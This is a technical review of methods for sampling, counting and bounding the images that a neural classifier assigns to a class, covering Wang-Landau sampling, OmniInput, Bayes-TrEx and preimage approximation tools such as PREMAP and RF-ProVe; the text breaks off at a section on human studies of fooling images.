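### Images as states of a physical system

A grid of 16 by 16 small magnets, each pointing up or down, has 2^256 possible arrangements. The energy of an arrangement depends on how many pairs of neighbouring magnets point in opposite directions. Only two arrangements (all up and all down) have the lowest energy, while an enormous number have energies in the middle of the range. The number of arrangements with a given energy is the density of states, and its natural logarithm is the entropy.

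Liu and colleagues treat an image x as the arrangement and the logit y(x) as its energy:

ρ(z) = the number of images x with y(x) = z

S(z) = ln ρ(z)

The classifiers have two classes, the digits 0 and 1, and output a single logit z. The confidence in "1" is sigmoid(z), so a positive logit gives the label "1" and a negative one gives "0". The images are grouped by logit into bins of width 1, so each bin is a slightly thickened level set, and ρ(z) is the number of images in the bin at z.

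### The Wang-Landau algorithm

Wang and Landau published their algorithm in 2001 for physical systems whose density of states is unknown. It walks from one image to the next and builds its estimate of S along the way:

1. Set two histograms to zero, one for the estimate of S and one, H, for the number of visits to each bin.
2. Propose a changed image x′ in place of the current image x.
3. Accept x′ with probability min(1, exp(S(x) − S(x′)) × q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x)), where S(x) is the current estimate for the bin of x. Otherwise stay at x.
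4. Add a fixed amount, ln f, to S in the bin where the walk now is, and add 1 to H there.
5. When the walk has visited all bins about equally often, halve ln f, reset H to zero, keep S and continue.

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, and the ratio corrects for proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other.

The acceptance rule gives each image a weight of 1/ρ̃(z), where ρ̃ is the current estimate of ρ. A bin contains ρ(z) images, so the walk spends a share of its time there proportional to ρ(z)/ρ̃(z). If the estimate is correct, this ratio is the same for every bin, and the walk visits every bin equally often. If the estimate for a bin is too low, the walk visits it too often, and each visit raises the estimate.

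The two-pixel "edge" classifier with 256 brightness steps has 510 images whose pixels differ by one step and only 2 whose pixels differ by all 255. Drawing images at random finds one of those two about once in 32,768 attempts. A converged Wang-Landau walk visits each of the 256 possible scores equally often, so it spends about one step in 256 on those two images. It always accepts a proposed move from one of the 510 images to one of the two, but accepts the reverse move with a probability of only 2/510, or 0.4%.

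The algorithm gives only relative counts, because adding the same number to S in every bin does not change the acceptance rule. Scaling the relative counts so that they add up to the known size of the input space gives absolute counts.

### Proposals that follow the gradient

The original algorithm proposes each new image by changing one random pixel to a random value. Liu and colleagues tried this on an MNIST classifier for 60 million steps, which took about ten days, but the walk covered only the logits from −55 to −53. Nearly every random change to a noisy image produces another noisy image with almost the same score, so the algorithm rarely proposes an image with a much different score.

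Their own version, gradient-based Wang-Landau (GWL), takes its proposals from an existing sampler called Gibbs-with-Gradients. The gradient of the logit shows which pixel changes would move the score most, and the slope of the histogram S shows whether rarer scores are higher or lower. Because the histogram is stepped, the team interpolates between neighbouring bins to get this slope. The sampler multiplies the gradient by the slope to find the changes most likely to lead to a rarer score, and proposes these more often. With these proposals, the walk reached every logit from −55 to 18 within two rounds.

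### A test on every 5-by-5 image

The team checked GWL against a complete count on a very small input space. They shrank MNIST zeros and ones to 5 by 5 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and trained a small convolutional network that classified them with 99.7% accuracy. There are 2^25, or 33,554,432, possible black-and-white images of this size, few enough for a computer to classify them all. After scaling, the GWL histogram matched the complete count almost exactly.

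The histogram had a single broad peak near −5, which corresponds to 99.3% confidence in "0". The team had expected a peak at zero, where the network would be undecided about meaningless patterns, with a small peak on either side for the real digits. Images with positive logits tended to have white pixels in the centre, as a "1" does, and images with very negative logits had black ones.

The match shows that the method and its code work when the walk can cover the whole space, but not that the walk has covered the space of 784-pixel images with 256 brightness levels per pixel.

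### Zeros, ones and noise

For the full-size test, Liu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the zeros and ones of MNIST, and it reached 97.8% accuracy. Using GWL, they estimated that most images in the input space have logits around −55 and that the number of images falls steadily as the logit rises. Real test digits have logits between about −20 and 12.

The network therefore assigns a typical frame of noise to "0" with more confidence than it assigns any test image of a zero. At a logit of −20, the confidence in "0" is two billionths below 1, and at −55 it is about 10^−24 below 1. The failed run of the original algorithm supports this part of the result, because even a walk that strongly favours unvisited scores could not get away from scores near −55 by random changes.

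The team then looked at images with the same scores as real digits. They divided the logits into intervals five units wide and took 200 images from each, 50,000 pixel changes apart so that successive images would be unrelated. They saw no recognisable digit among the hundreds of images whose logits were in the range of the test digits. More of the images had black backgrounds as the logit rose, and the team suspects that the network relies heavily on the background to tell the digits apart.

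Those bins do contain real digits, since the test images fall in them. If 200 independent images from a bin include no digit, then with 95% confidence digits make up less than about 1.5% of the bin. A sample of this size cannot distinguish a share of 1% from a share of 10^−1000.

The team also tried ResNet-18, which classified every test digit correctly. The first round of sampling found images with logits from about −220 to −33, none of them recognisable, and the number of images dropped sharply beyond that. The team sampled the range from −30 to 20 separately. Because the algorithm gives only relative counts, the counts from two runs without overlapping bins can't be compared, so Liu and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the images are distributed between the two ranges.

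The results may not fully apply to other networks, because these ones receive each pixel as one of 256 separate symbols, each with its own weights. Most classifiers receive brightness as a number. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, so training has adjusted the weights for grey values on far fewer examples, but random images consist mostly of grey values.

### A ratio larger than the input space

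In the preprint, Liu and colleagues also state that images with a logit of −20 are e^2000 times rarer than those with a logit around −55, and that images with a logit of 18 are e^5500 times rarer.

The second factor is impossible. The whole input space contains 256^784, or about e^4347, images, so the bin at −55 cannot contain more than that. The bin at 18 contains at least one image, because the sampler found some there. The ratio between the two bins is therefore at most e^4347, and the reported value is too large by a factor of at least e^1153. Scaling the counts to the correct total does not help, because the bin at 18 would then contain e^−1153 images.

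The error probably comes from stopping before the histogram had converged. A walk that stays in one region keeps adding to the bins there, and their estimates can rise well above the correct values before later rounds even them out. The published histogram comes from the fifth round. The test for moving to the next round was also loose. It required only that the difference in visits between the most and least visited bins be smaller than the average number of visits per bin, so counts ranging from 60 to 150 would pass if the average were 100.

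Liu and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that each of the two methods they combined has been proven to converge but that they have no such proof for the combination, and that the sampler converges slowly on larger networks. In the abstract of the version published at the ICML conference in 2023, they repeat that most unrecognisable images get very negative logits but give no ratio.

The smaller factor, e^2000, is possible, but it comes from the same histogram, so its exact value deserves little trust. The location of the peak and the steep fall towards higher scores are better supported.

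### Asking people to label the samples

A histogram of scores does not show whether the images in a bin deserve their label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNIINPUT*, added this step. Their sampler draws images from every bin, and people rate how well each image fits the class, here the digit 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating in a bin is r(z). If the classifier accepts every image with a logit of at least λ, its precision is the share of accepted images that really show a "1":

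precision(λ) = Σ r(z) ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z), with both sums over all bins with z ≥ λ

The classifier's recall is the share of all images of a "1" that it accepts, which is proportional to the upper sum, Σ r(z) ρ(z). Nobody knows how many images of a "1" the input space contains, but the number is the same for every classifier, so one can compare the recall of two networks without knowing it.

For example, suppose one bin contains a million images, none of them a "1", and a higher bin contains 100 images, 90 of which are. The precision is 90/1,000,100, or 0.009%, if the threshold accepts both bins, and 90% if it accepts only the higher one. When the bins differ in size by factors like e^100, the precision is practically equal to r(z) in the largest accepted bin, so errors in the counts hardly affect it as long as the same bin remains the largest. They do affect recall, which is proportional to the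 counts themselves.

The labelling takes relatively little work. In a test on one network, the precision-recall curve barely changed once people had rated 40 to 50 images per bin. The main results for MNIST were:

| Network | Accuracy on test digits | Images that score high for "1" | Result over the input space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 97.87% | Black background, no digit | Precision near zero |
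| Same type, trained with added noise | 99.33% | Almost no digits | Precision near zero |
| Fully connected network | 99.95% | Like a "0" with black and white exchanged | Second best |
| ResNet, trained with added noise | 99.95% | A "1" with noise | Probably the best |
| ResNet, trained as a generative model | – | A clear "1", with little variety | Fairly good precision, low recall |

Ordinary tests did not reliably distinguish these networks. When the team replaced the zeros in the test set with other symbols, the convolutional network did better than the fully connected one on Japanese characters but worse on a mixture of letters and digits. Because of the earlier sampling problems, the team left out a ResNet trained in the standard way.

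The ResNet trained with noise is an important exception to the results so far. People gave its images at logits of 40 to 43 average ratings between 0.83 and 0.90, although the sampler could have found any grid of pixels. Poor mixing could have inflated these ratings, because each round of the 2023 algorithm starts from a test image, and a walk that stayed near its start would show digits too often. But Liu and colleagues found no digits for the convolutional networks with the same sampler, so the difference between the networks is probably real.

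Adding noise did not have this effect on the convolutional network. Larger photographs did not give better results either. A ResNet that distinguished aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 with 93.34% accuracy had a precision of almost zero over the input space. The images with extreme logits seemed to contain shapes, but nothing people could identify.

The team also tested whether a program could replace the human raters. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images by the features that another network computes for them. A lower value means the collections are more alike. For the ResNet trained with noise, images at a logit of 43 had an FID of 360 from real ones and an average human rating of 0.9. For the convolutional network, images at a logit of 12 had a lower FID of 346 but a rating of 0. The network that computes the features is itself unreliable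 on unusual images.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a classifier with perfect precision and recall over the whole input space would also be a perfect generative model. If every image with a high logit showed a "1", sampling images with high logits would produce pictures of a "1". Such a classifier would need an estimate of p(image), which standard training does not provide.

### Bayes-TrEx and images from a model of the data

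Booth and colleagues instead ask which of the images someone might realistically encounter receive a given confidence. Their example is a classifier for corgis and bread. A realistic picture on which the classifier is undecided is more informative about its typical behaviour than an arbitrary picture altered until the classifier is exactly undecided, because the altered picture is very unlikely to occur.

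Their method, Bayes-TrEx, develops the approach of *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, the team's paper of 2020. Let p(x) be the probability of image x under a chosen model of the data, and let **p** be the list of class probabilities that the classifier f should return. The aim is to sample from

p(x | f(x) = **p**) ∝ p(x) · p(f(x) = **p** | x)

The last factor is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, which gives a sampler no guidance. As in the 2020 paper, the team therefore accepts near matches. They add an imaginary measurement u of the classifier's output with normally distributed error, and require the measurement to match the target:

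u_i | x ~ N(f_i(x), σ²), with σ = 0.05

p(x | u = **p**) ∝ p(x) · p(u = **p** | x)

For a target confidence of 1 in a single class i, the second factor is proportional to exp(−(1 − f_i(x))²/(2σ²)). With σ = 0.05, if an image with a confidence of 1 has a weight of 1, the weight is 0.61 at a confidence of 0.95, 0.14 at 0.9, and about 2 × 10^−22 at 0.5. As σ approaches zero, the samples approach the exact level set.

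The team does not need a formula for p(x) itself. They use a program g that turns a short description z into an image, and sample the description:

p(z | u = **p**) ∝ p(z) · p(u = **p** | g(z))

For MNIST, g is the image-generating part of a variational autoencoder (VAE) or a generative adversarial network (GAN), two kinds of network that learn to produce images like those in a collection. For CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with cubes, cylinders and spheres, z lists the objects with their positions, colours and other properties.

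Both samplers are walks that visit each description in proportion to its weight. The CLEVR drawing program has no usable gradients, so the walk makes small random changes to the scene and accepts or rejects them. For MNIST, the team used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows gradients as a ball rolls over a landscape. They stopped after 500 samples for CLEVR and 2,000 for MNIST, at 3.75 and 1.18 seconds each, so a run took 30 to 40 minutes. They had no reliable test for convergence, so they chose these limits based on experience and computing time. Unlike Wang-Landau sampling, Bayes-TrEx does not estimate how many images the set contains.

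### Confident mistakes on plausible images

The images Bayes-TrEx finds have confidences close to the target. When Booth and colleagues searched for MNIST images that the classifier would label "4" with a confidence of 1, the samples' confidence averaged 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The match was weaker on CLEVR, where samples for "two blue spheres" averaged 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

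To find confident mistakes, the team removes a class from the model of the data and then searches for images that the classifier assigns to that class with high confidence. In one CLEVR scene with only cylinders and cubes, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was exactly one sphere. A saliency map, which marks the pixels with the most influence on an output, highlighted a small red cylinder. Removing that cylinder lowered the confidence to 0.1%. When the team replaced the cubes in the data model with cones, a shape absent from the classifier's training data, they found scenes in which the classifier confidently counted cones as cubes.

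For MNIST, they trained a GAN on nine of the ten digits. The classifier's confident errors were often ones a person might make, such as labelling a thin 8 as "1" and certain styles of 6 and 9 as "4". None of these images looked like static, but a GAN trained on digits could hardly have produced static.

The classifier disagreed with the given label, with a confidence of at least 85%, on only 84 of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set. The team examined all 84 and judged that in 60 cases the given label was wrong and the classifier's was right or at least defensible, which left 24 real errors.

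Images for which the classifier has about equal confidence in two digits are also rare. The test set had 12, covering 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits. Bayes-TrEx found examples for 38 pairs using a VAE, which generates slightly blurred digits, but it rarely succeeded with a GAN, which generates sharper ones. Either the sampler was failing or the classifier almost never split its confidence this way on sharp digits. To test this, the team trained another classifier to divide its confidence equally between each digit and the next. The same sampler and GAN then found such images for all ten pairs, so the original classifier, rather than the sampler, explained the earlier failures.

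Booth and colleagues also compared two classifiers trained on house numbers, one of which had been adapted to MNIST using unlabelled digits. The adapted classifier was 71% accurate on MNIST, compared with 61% for the other. But among images classified with very high confidence, the adapted classifier was right 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the other. This suggests that adaptation increased overconfidence. The evidence is weak, because the team labelled ten images for each digit and classifier, and a difference of 8 in 100 could easily be due to chance.

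### Typical under which distribution?

GWL and Bayes-TrEx can examine the same superlevel set and return pictures that have nothing in common. Given a reference distribution μ, the probability of drawing image x from a set A is

μ(x | A) = μ(x)/μ(A) if x is in A, and 0 otherwise

The classifier determines A, and the researcher chooses μ. In the two-pixel example, about 4% of the images with a confidence of at least 0.9975 in "edge" contain a black pixel. Now suppose that 90% of the images in a collection are silhouettes, with one black pixel and one of random brightness, and that both pixels are random in the rest. About 98% of the images in this collection that reach 0.9975 contain a black pixel.

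Uniform sampling produces mostly noisy images even when the classifier makes no mistakes. If each stroke pixel in one drawing of a "1" can have any value in the brighter half of the range, and every other pixel any value in the darker half, there are 128^784, or about e^3804, possible images. People can still see the digit through the noise. Only 11^784, or about e^1880, of these images have every pixel within 10 steps of pure black or white, so the noisy versions outnumber the clean ones by a factor of e^1924. The typical images that a perfect classifier assigns to the class would therefore also be noisy digits, much like those that OmniInput found for the ResNet trained with noise. The convolutional network's fault is that its samples contain no digit under the noise, not that they are noisy.

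Some argue for counting all images equally because nobody knows in advance what a classifier will receive. Liu and colleagues give the example of a vehicle's camera that is shown a pattern designed to look like noise. Uniform sampling is useful for testing whether a network has learned to reject meaningless input, and for comparing networks on that ability. It is a poor way to predict how often a classifier will fail in use, because cameras do not produce random grids of pixels.

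A model of the data is better for that purpose, and for finding errors that engineers can correct with more training pictures. But the results are limited by the quality of the model, and Booth and colleagues warn that GANs and VAEs may not cover the full variety of the data.

An attacker chooses an image instead of sampling one from either distribution, so both kinds of sampling can miss images that a search finds in seconds. One example is the white canvas with a few hundred coloured dots from the hill-climbing experiments. Nearly blank images are so rare among all grids of pixels that a uniform sampler would practically never return one, and no collection of photographs resembles them.

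### Larger images

The largest images in the OmniInput experiments were 32-by-32 photographs from CIFAR-10, and the largest in the Bayes-TrEx experiments were computer-drawn scenes from CLEVR. In 2023, Liu and colleagues named ImageNet as a goal for more efficient samplers.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) later evaluated a wider range of models in *OmniInput*, including vision models and language models such as versions of GPT-2 and OLMo. They again checked the method by brute force on a small input space. The abstract equates the input space with "internet-scale data", whereas the 2023 paper counted every possible grid of pixels, so the reference distribution is now closer to the kind Booth and colleagues use.

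A uniform count for ImageNet would be much harder than for MNIST. There are about e^834,704 possible 224-by-224 colour images, so the entropy histogram could span a range 192 times as large as the one that GWL failed to measure correctly. The 1,000 classes are a smaller problem, because one can reduce the output to a single number, ln(p/(1 − p)) for the class of interest, and physicists already have versions of Wang-Landau sampling for several outputs at once.

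Sampling from a model of the data avoids most of those dimensions. Freiberger and colleagues' evolutionary search, for example, varied only the 7,056 inputs of Stable Diffusion's decoder. That is still a large number for Bayes-TrEx. Booth and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their method was limited to generators with few inputs, and that sampling reliably from generators with more inputs was an open problem.

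## Listing the set exactly and what it costs

Sampling produces examples and estimated counts. For a ReLU network, a finite list of inequalities on the pixel values can in principle describe every image with a given label, but the length of the list is an obstacle. Researchers in formal verification have produced complete lists for networks with very few inputs, and partial lists for limited changes to small images.

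### From linear regions to polytopes

Each linear region of a ReLU network corresponds to one pattern of which units are on (have a positive input) and which are off. Within the region, each logit is a linear function of the pixels, z_k = v_k · x + a_k. The region has flat sides because, once the states of the earlier units are fixed, a linear inequality in the pixels determines whether each unit is on or off.

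Inside the region, class j has the highest logit where

(v_j − v_k) · x + a_j − a_k ≥ 0 for every other class k.

These inequalities, combined with those for the units and the pixel limits 0 ≤ x_i ≤ 1, define a polytope, which is a bounded convex shape with flat sides. The images labelled j therefore form a union of polytopes, one for each linear region that contains an image labelled j.

The two-pixel "edge" classifier has two hidden units, max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which gives four possible on/off patterns. The units cannot both be on, and they are both off only on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, which has no area. That leaves two regions. Where x₁ > x₂, the "edge" logit is 20(x₁ − x₂) − 10 and the "flat" logit is 0, so the classifier picks "edge" if x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5. Since pixel values lie between 0 and 1, this region's "edge" images form the triangle with corners (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (1,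 0.5). The other region gives its mirror image. For a confidence of at least 0.9975, the "edge" logit must exceed the "flat" logit by at least 6, which changes the inequality to x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.8 and shrinks the triangles.

The same derivation works for ResNet-50, whose other operations are also piecewise linear, but not for vision transformers such as ViT-B/16. Their attention layers multiply together values that depend on the image, so the logits are not linear functions of the image in any region.

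### How many regions there are

A network with n units has 2^n conceivable on/off patterns. A small convolutional network for 32-by-32 colour images can have 28,800 units in its first layer alone, which allows about 10^8,670 patterns.

Geometry rules out many patterns. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a network that assigns a position in a square to one of four parking lots. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 units, so 2^20, or 1,048,576, patterns are conceivable. But each unit in the first layer divides the square along at most one line, and 10 lines divide a plane into at most 56 pieces. Within each piece, each unit in the second layer again adds at most one line, so the network has at most 56 × 56 = 3,136 regions. An exact method from 2020 listed the sets for the four labels with 10, 20, 7 and 15 polytopes, 52 in total.

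More generally, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that networks with random weights have far fewer patterns on average than the maximum, which grows exponentially with depth. In the paper's experiments, the number also stayed small throughout training, even on tasks where more patterns would help.

The number of patterns is small only relative to the maximum, and geometry rules out fewer of them as inputs are added. If a first layer has no more units than the network has inputs, and no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others', every pattern of that layer occurs somewhere in the unbounded input space. A layer of 100 units that reads the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit can therefore have 2^100, or about 10^30, patterns, although some may occur only at pixel values that no image can have.

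### Confidence levels are usually curved

The polytopes describe a label, or a minimum lead over each other class. A confidence is more complicated. Class j has a confidence of at least p where

Σ exp(z_k − z_j) ≤ (1 − p)/p, with the sum over all other classes k.

With two classes the sum has a single term, so taking logarithms gives a linear inequality. With three or more classes the boundary is generally curved, even inside one linear region. For example, with three classes the confidence is 0.99 when the leading logit is ahead of the other two by 4.7 and 6.9, or by 6.9 and 4.7. Halfway between these two cases both leads are 5.8 and the confidence is 0.994, but it would be 0.99 if the boundary were flat.

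Inside each region the superlevel set is still convex, because the sum of exponentials is convex, and its boundary lies between two polytopes. With 1,000 classes, a confidence of 0.99 requires a lead of at least 4.6 over every other class, and a lead of 11.5 over all of them guarantees it. A list of polytopes can therefore bound the set of images labelled "goose" at 0.99 or more from inside and outside, but it cannot match the set exactly.

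One could also choose a model whose sets are easier to write down. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* presents TRIO, a model in which every such set is exactly a finite union of ellipsoidal regions. TRIO can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but its guaranteed error shrinks only as Q^(−1/d), where Q is the number of components and d is the number of inputs. Halving that error takes 4 times as many components with two inputs, and 2^784 (about 10^236) times as many with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. This approach also doesn't list the sets of a classifier that already exists.

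### The difficulty of deciding and of counting

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that, for ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given region produces a given kind of output, for example whether some valid image makes "goose" lead every other class by 11.5. A proposed image is easy to check by running the network. But every other problem whose solutions are easy to check can be translated into this one, and no known algorithm solves all such problems in a time that grows only as a power of their size.

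Logic puzzles show where the difficulty comes from. Let a, b and c be black-and-white pixels with the values 0 and 1. The formula

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if "a or b or not c" is true and 0 otherwise, and it needs only one ReLU unit. A network can add up thousands of such clauses, so that its output reaches the maximum only for an image that satisfies all of them. Finding that image means solving the puzzle, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every puzzle.

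The other result, from *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, is that counting such inputs is #P-complete, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This does not follow automatically from the result on deciding. The proof shows that the translation from logic puzzles matches each solution of a puzzle with exactly one input of the network. Counting the inputs therefore also counts the solutions.

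In the paper, the exact counter took between 196 and 234 minutes on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. It did not finish within 24 hours on networks with five or ten inputs. It also failed on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units.

### What the hardness results imply for one network

These theorems describe how the work can grow across all possible networks. They do not apply to a single trained network, which may be an easy case. Listing the set for the two-pixel classifier, for example, takes a few lines of algebra.

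For an ordinary classifier, the decision problem is often easy when the answer is yes. One photograph of a goose with a confidence of 0.99 proves that the set is not empty, and the searches for fooling images usually take minutes or hours. Proving a "no" is harder, because it has to hold for every image in the region, but it can still be feasible. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units and so about 10^90 conceivable on/off patterns, yet Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, proved properties of these networks. It leaves units unresolved for as long as possible and splits a problem into "on" and "off" cases only when it has to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that such splits are often unnecessary in practice.

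The results also don't rule out estimates. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* presents an approximate counter that took about two hours to place one five-input network's share of unsafe inputs between 48.59% and 52.22%, with at least 99% confidence. Random sampling gives an interval of the same width and confidence from about 8,000 inputs, which such a network can process in well under a second. Only an exact count is hard here, though an estimate would be hard too if the share were too small for random sampling to find.

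The length of the list also limits how fast any algorithm can be. If the set consists of 10^30 separate polytopes, a program that finds each one instantly still has to write down all 10^30.

### Bounding the set from outside and filling it from inside

Approximate methods avoid most of the regions by replacing each undecided unit with straight lines above and below it. If the input z of a unit can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

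αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

Carrying these limits through all the layers gives two linear formulas, one that never exceeds the class's lead over another class and one that never falls below it. If the lower formula is positive for an image, that image is certainly in the set, and all such images together form an inner bound. The images where the upper formula is positive form an outer bound, which contains every member of the set and usually other images.

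In the two-pixel classifier, both units receive inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose we want the images with a confidence of at least 0.9975. Choosing α = 1 for one unit and α = 0 for the other gives the inner bound x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.8, which is one of the two triangles, so a single polytope covers half of the set. The upper formulas for the two units add up to exactly 1 everywhere, which allows a lead of 10 for every image, so the outer bound is the whole square and rules out no images. If we split the square along the diagonal, each unit is either on or off throughout each half. The limits are then exact, and both bounds give the two triangles.

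INVPROP, a method by Kotha and colleagues, computes outer bounds. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) reports a test on a control problem, finding the states from which a system would run into an obstacle. INVPROP took 18 seconds to compute a bound 1.46 times the size of the true set, while an earlier method took 43 seconds to compute one more than 4,000 times too large. The paper also reports results for networks with up to 167,000 units and up to 8,112 input values. An outer bound can rule inputs out, but it does not show that any input inside it belongs to the set.

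Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska approximate the set from inside in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023). Their algorithm computes one polytope for the whole input region, adjusts the values of α to make it as large as possible, then splits the region and repeats this in each part. It estimates the polytope's size from random points. The number of points inside changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The algorithm therefore replaces the yes-or-no test of whether each point is inside with a sigmoid, and follows the gradient of that instead. It can stop at any time, and every image in the polytopes found so far is proven to belong to the set.

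PREMAP extends this method and adds outer bounds. For the parking network, the exact method took about 53 minutes per label and needed 13 polytopes on average. PREMAP covered 94.5% of the set with 4 polytopes in 1.1 seconds.

Inputs inside the inner bound are certain members of the set, those outside the outer bound are certain non-members, and those in between are undecided. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) applies PREMAP2, an improved version of PREMAP, to a two-input network with an extra output for unfamiliar data. In 6.9 seconds, PREMAP2 found an inner bound covering 90% of the set of inputs that the network accepts as familiar. In another 2.9 seconds, it found an outer bound at most 10% larger than that set. The two bounds certify whether an input is in the set for nearly the whole of this two-dimensional input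 space, which is far smaller than the input space of an image classifier.

### Boxes with a statistical guarantee

Some of the remaining computation comes from requiring proof. In ε-ProVe, Marzari and colleagues instead test random points in boxes, which are regions where each input has its own lower and upper limit. If less than a share R of a box belongs to the set, the probability that n random points from the box all belong to it is below R^n. With R = 0.995 and n = 1,379, this probability is below 0.001. Applying the same overall confidence to 1,000 boxes at once takes about 2,760 points per box, only twice as many. The accepted boxes may contain points outside the set, but with high probability these make up at most 0.5% of each box.

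ε-ProVe tends to return a great number of small boxes. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, therefore developed RF-ProVe. It trains many shallow decision trees on 20,000 labelled random inputs, takes the boxes in which every training point belongs to the set, and tests those with too few points on new ones. Leaving out this test raised the error from 0.3% to more than 3% on two of three control tasks.

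The comparison below uses VCAS, another group of collision-avoidance networks, and Dubinsrejoin, an aerospace control task whose network has two hidden layers of 256 units. The target for both was 90% coverage.

| Method | VCAS: pieces | Coverage | Time | Dubinsrejoin: pieces | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 131 | 100% | 6,352 s | – | – | – |
| PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 12.8 s | 1,002 | 78.7% | 656 s |
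| ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.65 s | 4,929 | 85.0% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.3 s | 136 | 90.1% | 66 s |

The exact method could not handle a network as large as Dubinsrejoin's, and ε-ProVe had memory problems with it. Only RF-ProVe reached the target on both tasks.

These coverage figures are estimates from random samples. A theorem for RF-ProVe guarantees coverage, but it requires far more training points than the experiments used. At the stated resolution of 1/32 per input, even two inputs would need more than 1.4 million points. The guaranteed coverage also falls quickly as inputs are added. If the true set consists of boxes at least k resolution steps wide in each of N input dimensions, the guaranteed coverage is ((k − 2)/k)^N. For k = 100, this is 96% with two inputs and about one ten-millionth with 784.

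A more basic problem with using RF-ProVe on images is that it starts from uniformly random inputs and can only build boxes around those in the set. If random images practically never receive a given label, it returns an empty list.

### The largest image problems

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on an MNIST classifier with six layers of 100 units. They started from a real digit and changed it in one of two ways. Either every pixel could change by a small amount, or a small patch could take any values while the rest of the digit stayed fixed. They then listed only the changed images that kept the correct label, rather than all the images with that label.

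| Allowed changes | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels, by up to 0.07 | 40 | 75.6% | 29 s |
| All pixels, by up to 0.08 | 290 | 75.1% | 218 s |
| All pixels, by up to 0.09 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |
| 3-by-3 patch in the centre | 1 | 100% | 2.6 s |
| 4-by-4 patch in the centre | 678 | 42.7% | 514 s |
| 7-by-7 patch in a corner | 7 | 86.1% | 6 s |
| 8-by-7 patch in a corner | 954 | 21.4% | 677 s |

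Making the problem slightly larger can greatly increase the work. Adding seven pixels to the corner patch raised the number of polytopes from 7 to 954, yet they covered much less of the set. Even the largest change to all pixels spans only a cube with sides of 0.18 in 784 dimensions, which is about 10^−584 of the input space.

PREMAP2 works on larger pictures. Björklund and colleagues tested it on 32-by-32 colour images of traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects, letting a patch of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels vary freely. They aimed to fill 90% of the set from inside within ten minutes on one graphics processor. On traffic signs, PREMAP2 succeeded in 85% of cases for a fully connected network and 70% for a small convolutional one, compared with 50% and 36% for PREMAP. PREMAP2 took an average of 109 seconds for the first network and 204 for the second. Patches in the middle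 of the traffic signs and house numbers were harder than those near the edge, because the labels depend on the centre.

A 6-by-6 patch has 108 colour values, so it can take about 10^260 forms. A full image of this size can take about 10^7,398. These appear to be the largest images for which anyone has published such inner bounds. Björklund and colleagues name transformers and larger convolutional networks as future work. Marzari and colleagues left images out of their 2025 tests, partly because the existing methods already struggled with Dubinsrejoin. No one appears to have listed all the images that even an MNIST classifier assigns to one digit.

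High coverage on a larger problem could also be misleading. Coverage normally measures volume, which weights all possible images equally, so a list that covers 90% of a class by volume could contain no photographs, only noise. PREMAP2 can give some images more weight than others, but the user has to supply the weights.

### A list and a description

Marzari and colleagues argue for short lists because compact regions are easier to interpret. That is plausible for a controller whose inputs are speeds and distances, where a box means something like "slow and far away", but an inequality on pixels has no such simple meaning. For an ImageNet classifier, the 999 inequalities that make one class win in one linear region contain about 150 million coefficients, and the inequalities for the units add more. Nobody could tell from such a list whether the images in a polytope show geese, red stitching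 or nothing recognizable.

The length of a list is also a poor guide to whether a short description exists. For example, a classifier might take a row of 100 pixels, add up the absolute differences in brightness between neighbours, and answer "textured" if the total is at least 0.8. Each of the 99 differences can be positive or negative, which makes 2^99 linear regions. Each region contains some textured images, so the exact list has about 6 × 10^29 polytopes. A person can describe the same set in one sentence, as all rows whose absolute differences add up to at least 0.8.

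The opposite case is a two-class linear classifier trained directly on the pixels of photographs. Each class is a single polytope, defined by the limits on pixel values and one inequality with 150,528 coefficients. If those coefficients follow no pattern that people can put into words, the list doesn't describe the images, even though it contains only one polytope.

Even for the two-pixel classifier, someone has to notice that the two entries on the list, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.8 and x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.8, both describe images whose pixel values differ by at least 0.8. The methods above return the pieces without looking for such shared properties, so a person would still have to find out what the images in them have in common, if they share anything that people can see.

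## What people see in images that only the classifier recognises

Researchers who search for fooling images have seldom tested on anyone but themselves whether the images are unrecognisable. Psychologists have since shown such images to well over a thousand people. Their measurements are largely consistent, but the psychologists draw opposite conclusions.

### Guessing the classifier's label

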